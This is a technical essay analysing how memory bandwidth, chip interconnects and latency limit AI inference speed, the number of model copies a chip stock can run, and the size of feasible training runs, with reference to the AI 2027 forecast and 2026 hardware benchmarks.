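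Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the LessWrong forecast of model sizes mentioned earlier, estimates the speed of chips like these from the time needed to read a full HBM stack, because each token requires reading nearly everything in memory. Each stack in an H100 holds 16 gigabytes and delivers 0.8 terabytes per second, so a full read takes 20 milliseconds and the chip can do at most 50 per second. Adding more chips doesn't help if their memory is also full, because the amount of data to read grows as fast as the bandwidth.

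The results of Davies and colleagues follow the same rule. Their HBM3e die takes 24 milliseconds to read its 96 gigabytes, which allows 42 passes per second. When they filled the memory with long-context users, each user got between 41 and 43 tokens per second, for all three models and for systems of 8, 32 and 128 dies. With 128 dies, Llama 3 405B can therefore generate 743 tokens per second for one user or about 42 for each of several hundred users. A developer can choose any balance of speed and number of users between these two.

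The rule also ties speed to model size. GPUs in one rack can exchange data fast enough to share the work of a single layer, but links between racks are slower. When a model is too large for one rack, engineers arrange several racks in a pipeline. Each rack holds some of the layers, and every token passes through the racks in turn. Together the racks hold more weights, but for each token they read their weights one rack after another instead of all at once.

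Suppose that weights fill half of the memory and KV caches the other half. If *t* is the time to read a full stack and the pipeline has *N* racks, then

time per pass = *N* × *t*/2 + *t*/2 = (*N* + 1) × *t*/2

The first term is the time spent reading weights, which grows with each added rack. The second is the time spent reading caches, which stays the same because each rack reads only the caches of the requests it is processing. For three racks of NVIDIA's GB200, the result is 48 milliseconds.

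Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second and assumes that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so each pass may take up to 37.5 milliseconds. The formula then gives the longest pipeline that can complete a pass in that time, and the pipeline's memory determines the largest model it can hold at 4 bits per weight.

| Chip | Time to read a full stack | Longest pipeline | Largest model |
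|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20 ms | 2 servers | 1.3 trillion weights |
| GB200 | 24 ms | 2 racks | 27 trillion |
| GB300 | 36 ms | 1 rack | 20 trillion |
| Rubin | 13 ms | 4 racks | 83 trillion |

The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, yet the largest model it can serve at this speed is smaller. NVIDIA added capacity without adding bandwidth, so reading a full stack takes longer. Rubin has the same capacity as the GB300 but 2.75 times the bandwidth, and it can serve a model up to four times as large at this speed.

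These models could run at 80 tokens per second, but developers may not be able to afford to train them. Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion weights and use 1.3 trillion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, those active weights would take up 650 gigabytes, 1.6 times as much as the Llama yardstick. If the guess is about right, the yardstick is a reasonable guide to how fast a leading model could run for a single user.

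Under the rule, if AI researchers improved models during a software intelligence explosion mainly by making them larger, each new generation would think more slowly on the same chips. Better training methods for models of the same size would make the copies more capable without slowing them down.

### The fastest services in late 2026

Companies now sell access to leading models at speeds close to the theoretical limits for HBM. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, that produces up to 750 tokens per second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, roughly what is expected from chips whose memory is nearly full.

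The fast version runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among 900,000 cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, so it can read its whole memory in about 2 microseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a set of layers and passes only the intermediate results between wafers. Cerebras says the fast version uses the same weights at the same precision as the standard service, so the speed doesn't come from a smaller or simplified model.

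Reading a full wafer takes about one ten-thousandth as long as reading a full HBM stack, but Cerebras's service is only 14 times as fast because most of its time goes to other work. In an earlier post, Cerebras reported running the yardstick model, Llama 3.1 405B, at 969 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, or 1.03 milliseconds per token. The wafers can read the 810 gigabytes of weights in about 0.04 milliseconds, so reading them accounted for less than 4% of the time. The rest went to arithmetic, communication and other overhead.

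With 16-bit weights, LIMINAL's limit for 128 HBM3e dies would be about 465 tokens per second. Cerebras was about twice as fast as this ideal HBM system because it almost eliminated the time spent reading weights. That gain is small for hardware that nearly removes the memory wall, which supports LIMINAL's prediction that other delays take over soon after memory gets faster.

GPUs are still competitive at high speeds. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that GPT-6 Astra runs on Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed. If its standard speed is similar to that of OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, the top speed would be about 430 tokens per second. NVIDIA used speculative decoding to pass 1,000 tokens per second per user on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights. LMSYS notes that Xiaomi claims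 the same speed for a model with a trillion weights.

Ordinary commercial services are much slower. *VentureBeat's Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on Cerebras's hardware. This was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud service, which therefore ran at about 146 tokens per second. Sankaralingam puts the limit for the related Kimi K2 at 2,600 tokens per second on 128 GPUs. Much of the difference is probably due to price, since cloud companies have little reason to reserve so many chips for one customer.

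Chipmakers are also combining the two kinds of memory. NVIDIA describes a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips that works alongside a rack of Rubin GPUs during decode. The Groq chips together have 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth. They handle the parts of each layer that contain most of the weights, while the GPUs, which have much more memory, handle the parts that read the KV cache. Each Groq chip has about as much memory as the SRAM-only chip in LIMINAL and somewhat more bandwidth, so a design that was hypothetical in 2025 now has a close commercial counterpart.

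### How this compares with human thought

The compute forecast that accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates the speed of human thought at about 13 tokens per second. By this measure, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol thinks about 4 times as fast as a person, and the Ultrafast version about 58 times as fast, which means it could get through a working year of 1,800 hours in about 31 hours. The yardstick model's synchronization cap of 1,760 tokens per second is about 135 times human speed, and 10,000 tokens per second is about 770 times.

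The conversion is very rough. Thirteen tokens are about ten words, and people speak at only two or three words per second, so the same services would be about four times further ahead if compared with speech. It is also unclear whether a token of written reasoning represents a fixed amount of human thought. An experienced researcher may see in one second that an idea won't work, while a model writes a thousand tokens to reach the same conclusion. At 750 tokens per second, the model would be slightly slower than the researcher. On other tasks, such as reading a long report, the model has a further advantage because it processes the input in parallel.

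Memory bandwidth doesn't seem to keep AI researchers slower than human ones. Even if a model needed ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the fastest service would still be nearly six times as fast, and it could work day and night. The sceptical argument is stronger as a claim about how much faster models can get. Going from 750 to 10,000 tokens per second would be a 13-fold increase, or fewer than four doublings, and would require substantial changes to the models. Faster thinking can therefore give an intelligence explosion a strong start, but most of the later growth would have to come from more capable copies or more of them.

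The time taken to finish a task is a better measure of speed than tokens per second, and it improves less. Cerebras tested the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as law, finance and engineering, and found that it finished them 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. It was 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in which the model spends most of its time generating text.

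If the tokens really came 14 times as fast, a 5.6-fold gain implies that about 12% of the original time went to things that faster decoding doesn't affect, such as waiting for tools to run. Even an infinitely fast model would then finish these tasks less than nine times as quickly as the standard one. AI research probably involves more waiting than office work does, because it includes experiments that can run for hours or days. OpenAI says that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to allow several rounds in one working day. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that keeps the chips busy all night.

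## How many copies a fixed stock of chips can run

A developer can generate more total tokens per second from a fixed stock of chips by running more copies of a model, although each copy then runs more slowly. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 Blackwell-class dies can run one copy of DeepSeek-V3, with a context of 128,000 tokens, at 657 tokens per second. The same dies have enough memory for about 2,700 copies, which would each run at 41 tokens per second and together produce 112,000 tokens per second.

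### How copies share the weights

At each step, the chips can read the weights once for a whole batch of copies, but they have to read a separate cache for each copy, because each cache holds results computed from that copy's own text.

Let *W* be the size of the weights, *c* the size of one copy's cache, *B* the number of copies and *M* the combined memory bandwidth of the chips. As long as memory is slower than arithmetic,

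time per token = (*W* + *B* × *c*) / *M* + synchronization time

Each copy's speed is one divided by this time, and total output is *B* times that speed. With only a few copies, the weights make up almost all the data, so adding another copy barely slows the others. With thousands, the caches make up almost all the data, and total output approaches a ceiling of *M*/*c*. Doubling the context length doubles *c* and halves the ceiling.

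The formula also implies that when a batch is large enough to slow each copy to half its top speed, total output is exactly half the ceiling.

### From one fast copy to thousands of slow ones

The published figures for DeepSeek-V3 are enough to work out the cases between one copy and 2,700. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the model needs 629 gigabytes of memory for one user and 762 for 32, so the weights take up 625 gigabytes and each copy adds about 4.3. The weights are 671 billion bytes, but the study's figures appear to be in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones. Together, the 128 dies read 512 terabytes per second, and synchronization adds 0.27 milliseconds per token.

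The first and last rows of the table are results from the study. The three rows between them are not in the study but follow from the formula. The last column uses the AI 2027 estimate that humans think at 13 tokens per second.

| Copies on 128 dies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Speed relative to human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 657 | 657 | 50 times |
| 50 | about 520 | 26,000 | 40 times |
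| 200 | about 315 | 63,000 | 24 times |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 101,000 | 8 times |
| 2,700 | 41 | 112,000 | 3 times |

Going from one copy to 200 roughly halves the speed of each copy and multiplies total output by almost 100. Going from 200 to 2,700 makes each copy nearly eight times slower and less than doubles total output. A developer who values speed would therefore stop adding copies well before the memory is full. At 200 copies, the weights and caches fill only about an eighth of it.

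The speeds in the table's top rows are too low, because a single copy that reads only the active experts could reach about 2,400 tokens per second. This advantage shrinks quickly as more copies share a batch. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, so if the selection is random, 50 copies together need about 80% of the experts and 100 copies need 96%. The speed at 50 copies would rise to about 600 tokens per second, while the rows for 200 or more copies would barely change.

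Real systems show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, each received 160.9 tokens per second. With 1,536 at a time, each received 31.9, and total output was 61 times as high. But the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds when there were only five at a time.

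A large enough batch can almost remove the memory wall for some models. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, and by the study's formulas the dies perform 512 operations for each byte of cache they read. That is close to the die's ridge point of about 560 operations per byte, so with 2,700 copies the arithmetic units would be busy about nine-tenths of the time. For Llama 3 405B, the dies perform only 32 operations per byte. The same dies can hold about 380 copies of Llama at this context length, and about nine-tenths of their arithmetic capacity would go unused.

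### What a million copies would need

At 2,700 copies per 128 dies, a million copies of DeepSeek-V3 need about 47,000 dies, or about 24,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which have two dies each. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), NVIDIA had sold 1.9 million GB200 GPUs alone by the end of 2025. A million copies at 315 tokens per second would need 640,000 dies, or 320,000 GPUs.

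These counts assume that the hardware runs at its theoretical peak. When Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 measured runs, real systems achieved only about 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. At that rate, the 47,000 dies would still hold a million copies, because that number depends on memory capacity, but each copy would produce about 12 tokens per second, roughly the speed of human thought.

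A coding-agent benchmark from Artificial Analysis gives a similar number of GPUs. It replays real agent sessions to measure how many a system can serve at once within set speed targets. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GPU for its GB300, or about 17,000 GPUs for a million agents. The close agreement is partly luck, because agents probably spend some time waiting for tools, and the GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200.

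Larger models reduce the number of fast copies much more than the number of slow ones. If DeepSeek-V3's weights took up twice as much memory but its caches stayed the same size, the 128 dies would still hold about 2,600 slow copies, but at 300 tokens per second they could run only about 75, down from 220. Doubling the context instead of the weights would halve both numbers, to about 1,360 slow copies or 110 fast ones.

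In practice, bigger models tend to have bigger caches. The compute forecast for AI 2027 includes a model with 10 trillion weights whose cache uses 25 gigabytes for a context of only 20,000 tokens, about 35 times as much per token as DeepSeek-V3 needs. With 4-bit weights, 128 dies would hold about 290 copies of such a model, so a million copies would need about 440,000 dies.

The links between chips also matter, because each group of chips that works together needs its own set of weights. Eight dies have 768 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill most of it and leave room for only 33 caches of 128,000 tokens, so sixteen separate groups of eight could run about 530 copies. The same 128 dies run five times as many when they are joined into one group.

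Operators also need to keep some memory free, because a copy's cache grows as it generates tokens. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small reasoning model on a single NVIDIA H200. With 10,000 requests allowed at once, the caches filled the memory almost immediately. The serving software had to pause some requests to make room and later repeat their prefill, so the gain from the larger batch collapsed. In the paper's sample of reasoning problems, 45% of the answers were longer than 5,000 tokens, and serving software can't identify the long ones in advance.

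A copy waiting for an experiment doesn't need to keep its cache in HBM. Nexithon Technologies describes how the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight GPUs and moved caches to shared flash storage. Each GPU produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour as with HBM alone. Without the extra storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations the system had already done.

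### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of an AI research workforce comes from the scenario AI 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. Dean did not expect the share to rise further, because research labour would already be abundant and the chips would be more useful for experiments.

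The forecast's detailed table has lower figures than its summary. For the last quarter of 2027, the table lists 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens per second, or about 33 times human speed. The million copies in the summary would produce about 2.5 times as many tokens in total.

Both versions depend on a specialized chip that did not exist when Dean wrote. It has 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of HBM, and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The company would use 10,000 of these chips to run its AI researchers, for a total bandwidth of 7.2 million terabytes per second.

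With 600,000 copies each running at 430 tokens per second, that bandwidth lets the chips read 28 gigabytes per token for each copy. Dean assumes that the model has shrunk to 2 trillion weights by then, which take up one terabyte at 4 bits each. If ten chips share one set of weights, each read of the weights serves 600 copies, which works out to 1.7 gigabytes per copy. That leaves about 26 gigabytes for the cache, slightly more than the 25 that Dean assumes for the much larger model with 10 trillion weights, so the detailed table passes the test.

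Running the summary's million copies leaves about 10 gigabytes for each cache. A cache like Llama 3 405B's would fit at 20,000 tokens, where it takes up about 5 gigabytes, but not at 128,000 tokens, where it takes up over 30. DeepSeek-V3's cache would fit even at 128,000 tokens, because it needs only 4.3 gigabytes. If the chips achieved just 30% of their peak bandwidth, each cache would have only about 2 gigabytes, and even at 20,000 tokens it would have to be strongly compressed to fit.

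Synchronization could be a bigger problem than bandwidth. At 50 times human speed, a copy has about 1.5 milliseconds for each token. Dean's model with 10 trillion weights has 250 layers. With three synchronizations per layer, the latencies that Davies and colleagues assume would add 0.15 milliseconds per token in a small group of chips or 1.1 milliseconds in a large one. Dean assumes the links are fast enough and does not calculate this delay. A model with fewer layers would spend less time synchronizing.

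Dean assumes the new chip has twice as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, while NVIDIA's B200 has slightly less than an H100. If the company used B200s for the same 6% of its computing power, it could run a little under half as many copies at the same speed.

Some of the forecast's other assumptions have held up so far. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year. Dean also projected that the leading company would use computing power equal to that of 4 million H100s in 2026. A million slow copies of DeepSeek-V3 would use about 1.5% of that, and a million copies running at 315 tokens per second would use about 20%.

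Bandwidth therefore doesn't rule out the workforce in AI 2027. The assumption that a model with 2 trillion weights could be superintelligent is more doubtful. Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the best model fivefold during 2027 while it becomes far more capable. The smaller size adds little to the workforce because hundreds of copies already share the weights. Total output in the table rises 3.7-fold over the year, but the number of chips rises 2.5-fold, so the smaller model accounts for a factor of only about 1.5.

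### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, about 3.4 million, could produce running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. The estimate included reading the input (prefill), which Davies and colleagues left out. Prefill mostly uses arithmetic, while writing the output (decode) mostly uses memory bandwidth. Serving software can therefore overlap them, reading one user's input while it writes another's output, and the slower of the two resources then limits throughput.

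For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of 72 GB200s takes

time per batch = the larger of (1.5 × *B*) and (869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

The first term is the time needed for arithmetic. In the second, 869 milliseconds is roughly the time needed to read the weights a thousand times, once per output token, and 0.5 × *B* is the time needed for the caches. The terms are equal at about 869 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. With 25,000 input tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the arithmetic it needs grows with the square of the input length.

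Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match the measured runs and required at least 35 tokens per second for every user. Dividing its total tokens per second by 35 gives the largest number of copies that could run at once.

| Input and output tokens per request | Tokens per second, worldwide | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
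| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A company with 5% of these GPUs could run about 700,000 copies even with the longest inputs. That is fewer than the "at least millions" of top researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for one developer, but the estimate in the last row is probably too low for research agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips process 128 input tokens for every token they generate. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of this input processing. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of long coding sessions in which chips can reuse stored results for more than 95% of the input.

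Smaller models would allow many more copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon run on cheap models. These agents may be of little use for frontier research, where a few better researchers can be worth more than many extra ones.

Customers also compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. A developer that wanted a large research workforce might have to turn away paying users, which would reduce its revenue but not the number of copies its chips could physically run.

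### Capacity has grown faster than arithmetic

The number of agents that the world's chips can run has recently grown faster than their arithmetic speed, whereas a tightening memory wall should make it grow more slowly. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could thus support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

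The difference between individual chips is even larger. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the agent capacity of an H100 on the index, but only 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. In the coding-agent benchmark, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of about 41. The GB300 has only about twice the memory of the H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth.

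Most of the gain probably comes from the space left for caches. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500, which leaves about 17 gigabytes per GPU. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and stores the same weights only once, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per GPU, 16 times as much. Larger groups matter even when the chips are the same. According to Nexithon Technologies, GPUs from the GB300's generation have 1.9 times as much capacity in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

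This is good evidence against the claim that the memory wall has recently become a tighter limit on the number of AI workers. It doesn't show that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has stopped rising from one chip to the next. The GB300 does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 with the same bandwidth, yet it can hold more copies because it has more memory. Across the world's chips, Epoch AI estimated in May that total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold per year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, so it expected arithmetic to become the limit in the long run.

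The improvement may not last. Once weights take up only a small part of a chip group's combined memory, adding more chips to the group frees little extra space. Agents' contexts are also getting longer, which uses up some of the gain. And all of this growth came from new hardware, whereas during a software intelligence explosion the developer would have only the memory it started with. The workforce could then grow only through smaller caches, smaller models or software that wastes less bandwidth.

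## How data movement limits large training runs

Running more copies of a model doesn't make it more capable. To get a more capable model, a developer usually has to train again, which spreads a single job over far more chips than serving does. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months.

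Training proceeds in rounds, each with a new batch of text. The chips run its tokens forward through the layers and compare the model's predictions with the real text. They then work backward through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error (the loss), and update all the weights. The layers have to run in order within a round, and each round needs the weights from the round before, so extra chips can't shorten either sequence.

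### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups work independently until the end of the training step, when they add up their gradients. To do this, each group has to receive about two numbers for every weight in the model.

Pipeline parallelism divides the layers among the groups, as in the multi-rack pipelines described earlier. This requires little traffic, but groups at the end of the pipeline are idle until the first results reach them. Engineers therefore cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With *n* groups and a simple schedule, the groups are idle for (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For eight groups, this is 47% with 8 pieces and 11% with 56. Better schedules can remove the idle time almost completely, but the chips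 still use each weight fewer times per reading when the pieces are smaller.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across chips. The chips have to combine partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers use this method only where links are fastest, such as within a server. Expert parallelism, which works only for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's data to the chips that hold the experts that will process it.

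The table gives the total traffic per weight update for *n* groups, based on formulas from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). *N* is the number of weights, *B* the batch size in tokens, *L* the number of layers, and *d* the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token between layers.

| Method | What the groups divide | Numbers exchanged per update |
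|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | 2*N*(*n* − 1) |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | 2*Bd*(*n* − 1) |
| Tensor | The matrices in each layer | about 16*BLd*√*n*, for large *n* |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | 2*Bd*(*L* − 1)(*n* − 1)/*n* |

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting work across chips. The training run for Falcon-180B, an open model with 80 layers, used 4,096 GPUs, split 64 ways by data, 8 ways by pipeline and 8 ways by tensor. The tensor split moves well over 100 times as much data as the pipeline split, although both divide the work by eight. But tensor traffic grows only with the square root of the number of groups, so the tensor split becomes more attractive in very large clusters. If network bandwidth is the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split.

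### Where utilization starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run can be before chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator. For a run of a given size, it calculates the model's shape and batch size from scaling rules, tries every combination of the four methods, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in time. In the simulation, chips never fail and tokens spread evenly over the experts, so real runs would probably do somewhat worse.

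Utilization falls because the work in one update grows more slowly than the work in the whole run. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights then needs ten times as many tokens, so training it takes 100 times as much arithmetic and, to finish in the same time, 100 times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, each update involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per update.

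If a chip or server gets too small a share of a matrix multiplication, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 multiplying square matrices of 8-bit numbers is limited by memory bandwidth unless the matrices are at least about 900 numbers wide. A server with eight H100s needs a much larger piece of each weight matrix, about 26,000 numbers wide, or its chips wait for data from other servers.

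In the simulations, utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at the following sizes.

| Chip | Ordinary (dense) models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

The H100 reaches its limit earlier than the older A100 because NVIDIA increased its arithmetic speed more than its memory and network bandwidth. The same imbalance makes decode slow, and it would get worse if future chips continued the pattern.

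Runs beyond this point are still possible, but they cost more. When bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. The estimated limit is uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude because it depends on the square of most of the assumptions.

### The latency wall

Latency, unlike bandwidth, sets a limit that adding chips cannot overcome. In Epoch AI's derivation, a model with *N* weights trains on 20*N* tokens, so with batches of *B* tokens it needs 20*N*/*B* updates. If the run must finish within time *t*, each update can take at most *tB*/(20*N*).

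Each layer involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If the chips have to exchange results after each one, an update takes at least 4 × layers × latency. That minimum has to fit into the time available for an update, so

*N* ≤ *t* × *B* / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a latency of 9 microseconds, about half for starting a matrix multiplication on the chip and half for the network. With 120 layers, each update then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens per batch, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. With 20 tokens per weight, a model with N weights needs 120*N² operations, so the limit is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

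Smaller runs are far from this limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion weights in 4.6 million updates, and latency alone would add up to only about five and a half hours.

Latency starts to lower utilization in training runs about a ninth as large as those at the wall, because the fastest way of sending a batch through the layers leaves many chips idle. Better hardware could raise both limits. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, utilization falls at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and connecting all H100s as fast as those within one server raises that point to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting latency tenfold as well raises it to 5 × 10^31. But latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017, according to Epoch AI.

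### Larger batches and shallower models

The largest feasible run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers allows four times as much training in the same time on the same hardware. Batch size and number of layers are both software choices, so AI researchers could work on them during a software intelligence explosion.

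A batch can't grow indefinitely without wasting data. Each update uses an estimate of the gradient, and a larger batch makes that estimate more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that adding tokens to each batch improves the update little, so the run needs more tokens in total to reach the same loss.

Better models appear to tolerate larger batches, because it takes more text to detect their remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Epoch AI also tried Zhang and colleagues' 2024 rule, in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. The most optimistic rule comes from Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek. The middle column of the table gives each rule's result for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

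| Batch-size rule | Batch size at 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Utilization falls at |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 27 million tokens | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 million tokens | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Bi and colleagues | 530 million tokens | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The choice of rule changes the limit by five orders of magnitude, more than any hardware change in the simulations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last result rather optimistic, partly because Bi and colleagues trained many of their models on more than the usual 20 tokens per weight.

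Later experiments support larger batches, at least for small models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took versions of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They trained each version for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, looking for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, this batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. That is about four times the batch size in the latency calculation, and would raise the limit from that calculation sixteenfold.

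The levelling off is less encouraging, because if the critical batch size of much larger models also stopped growing at 17 million tokens, it would fall short of the 27 million that even the baseline rule gives for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Earlier studies found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, and a run of that size would use several hundred times as much data as these experiments. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve fits that pattern. They also found that starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice during training let the smaller model reach a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

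The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that a newer optimizer, Muon, needed fewer tokens than the standard AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage did not shrink at very large batch sizes. However, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that the advantage narrowed at the largest batches in tests on a model with 320 million weights. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in a run of 10.4 billion tokens and found that the loss changed by less than 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives a critical batch size of only about 0.9 million tokens for a run that short. Better optimizers may therefore raise the limit, but all these tests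 are many orders of magnitude smaller than the runs in question.

A shortage of new text could push developers toward smaller batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that small batches worked best when models trained on the same data many times, probably because their noisier gradients reduce memorization. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best batch had 262,000 tokens, about a third to a fifth of what two published rules recommend. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights trained repeatedly on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years to approach its best result, because it would need so many sequential updates.

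Developers would not wait that long, and larger batches lose only some of the benefit. At eight times the best batch size, reshuffling documents between passes and changing how the model stores its vocabulary cut the loss from 3.124 to 3.030. That closes more than half of the original gap to the small batch's earlier result of 2.977, though it is still worse than the 2.946 Min achieved with the small batch.

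There is less evidence about depth. In one large set of published models, the number of layers grew roughly as *N*^0.27, almost fast enough to cancel the gain from the baseline's growing batches. The developers did not test whether the models needed so many layers. If models could grow without adding layers, the latency wall would move by many orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI considers this less likely than larger batches.

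### Training with less communication

The limits above assume that all chips work from the same weights at every update. In DiLoCo, a method published by Douillard and colleagues in 2024, each group of chips instead trains its own copy of the model for many updates before the groups combine their changes. Combining changes every 100 updates, instead of after every update, reduces data-parallel traffic about a hundredfold.

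This would help most when slow links connect distant groups of chips, for instance in separate data centres. It doesn't reduce traffic inside each group, where the chips still have to exchange results layer by layer. It could raise the latency wall only if training many copies side by side reduced the number of updates each copy needs. That is uncertain, as it is for larger batches, because groups that process different text at the same time might learn much of the same thing.

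Min tried DiLoCo and a related method, hoping to combine the benefits of small batches with the parallelism of large ones. Some of the alternatives looked promising, but none gave clear or consistent improvements. These experiments concerned repeated data and did not test how much communication DiLoCo saves, so they are only weak evidence against it.

### How close current models are to the limit

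Utilization would start to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) expected the largest runs to reach in about three years if they kept growing 4.2-fold a year. The models that companies sell in late 2026 appear to be well below that size. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on the company's training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 200 times below the level where utilization would start to fall.

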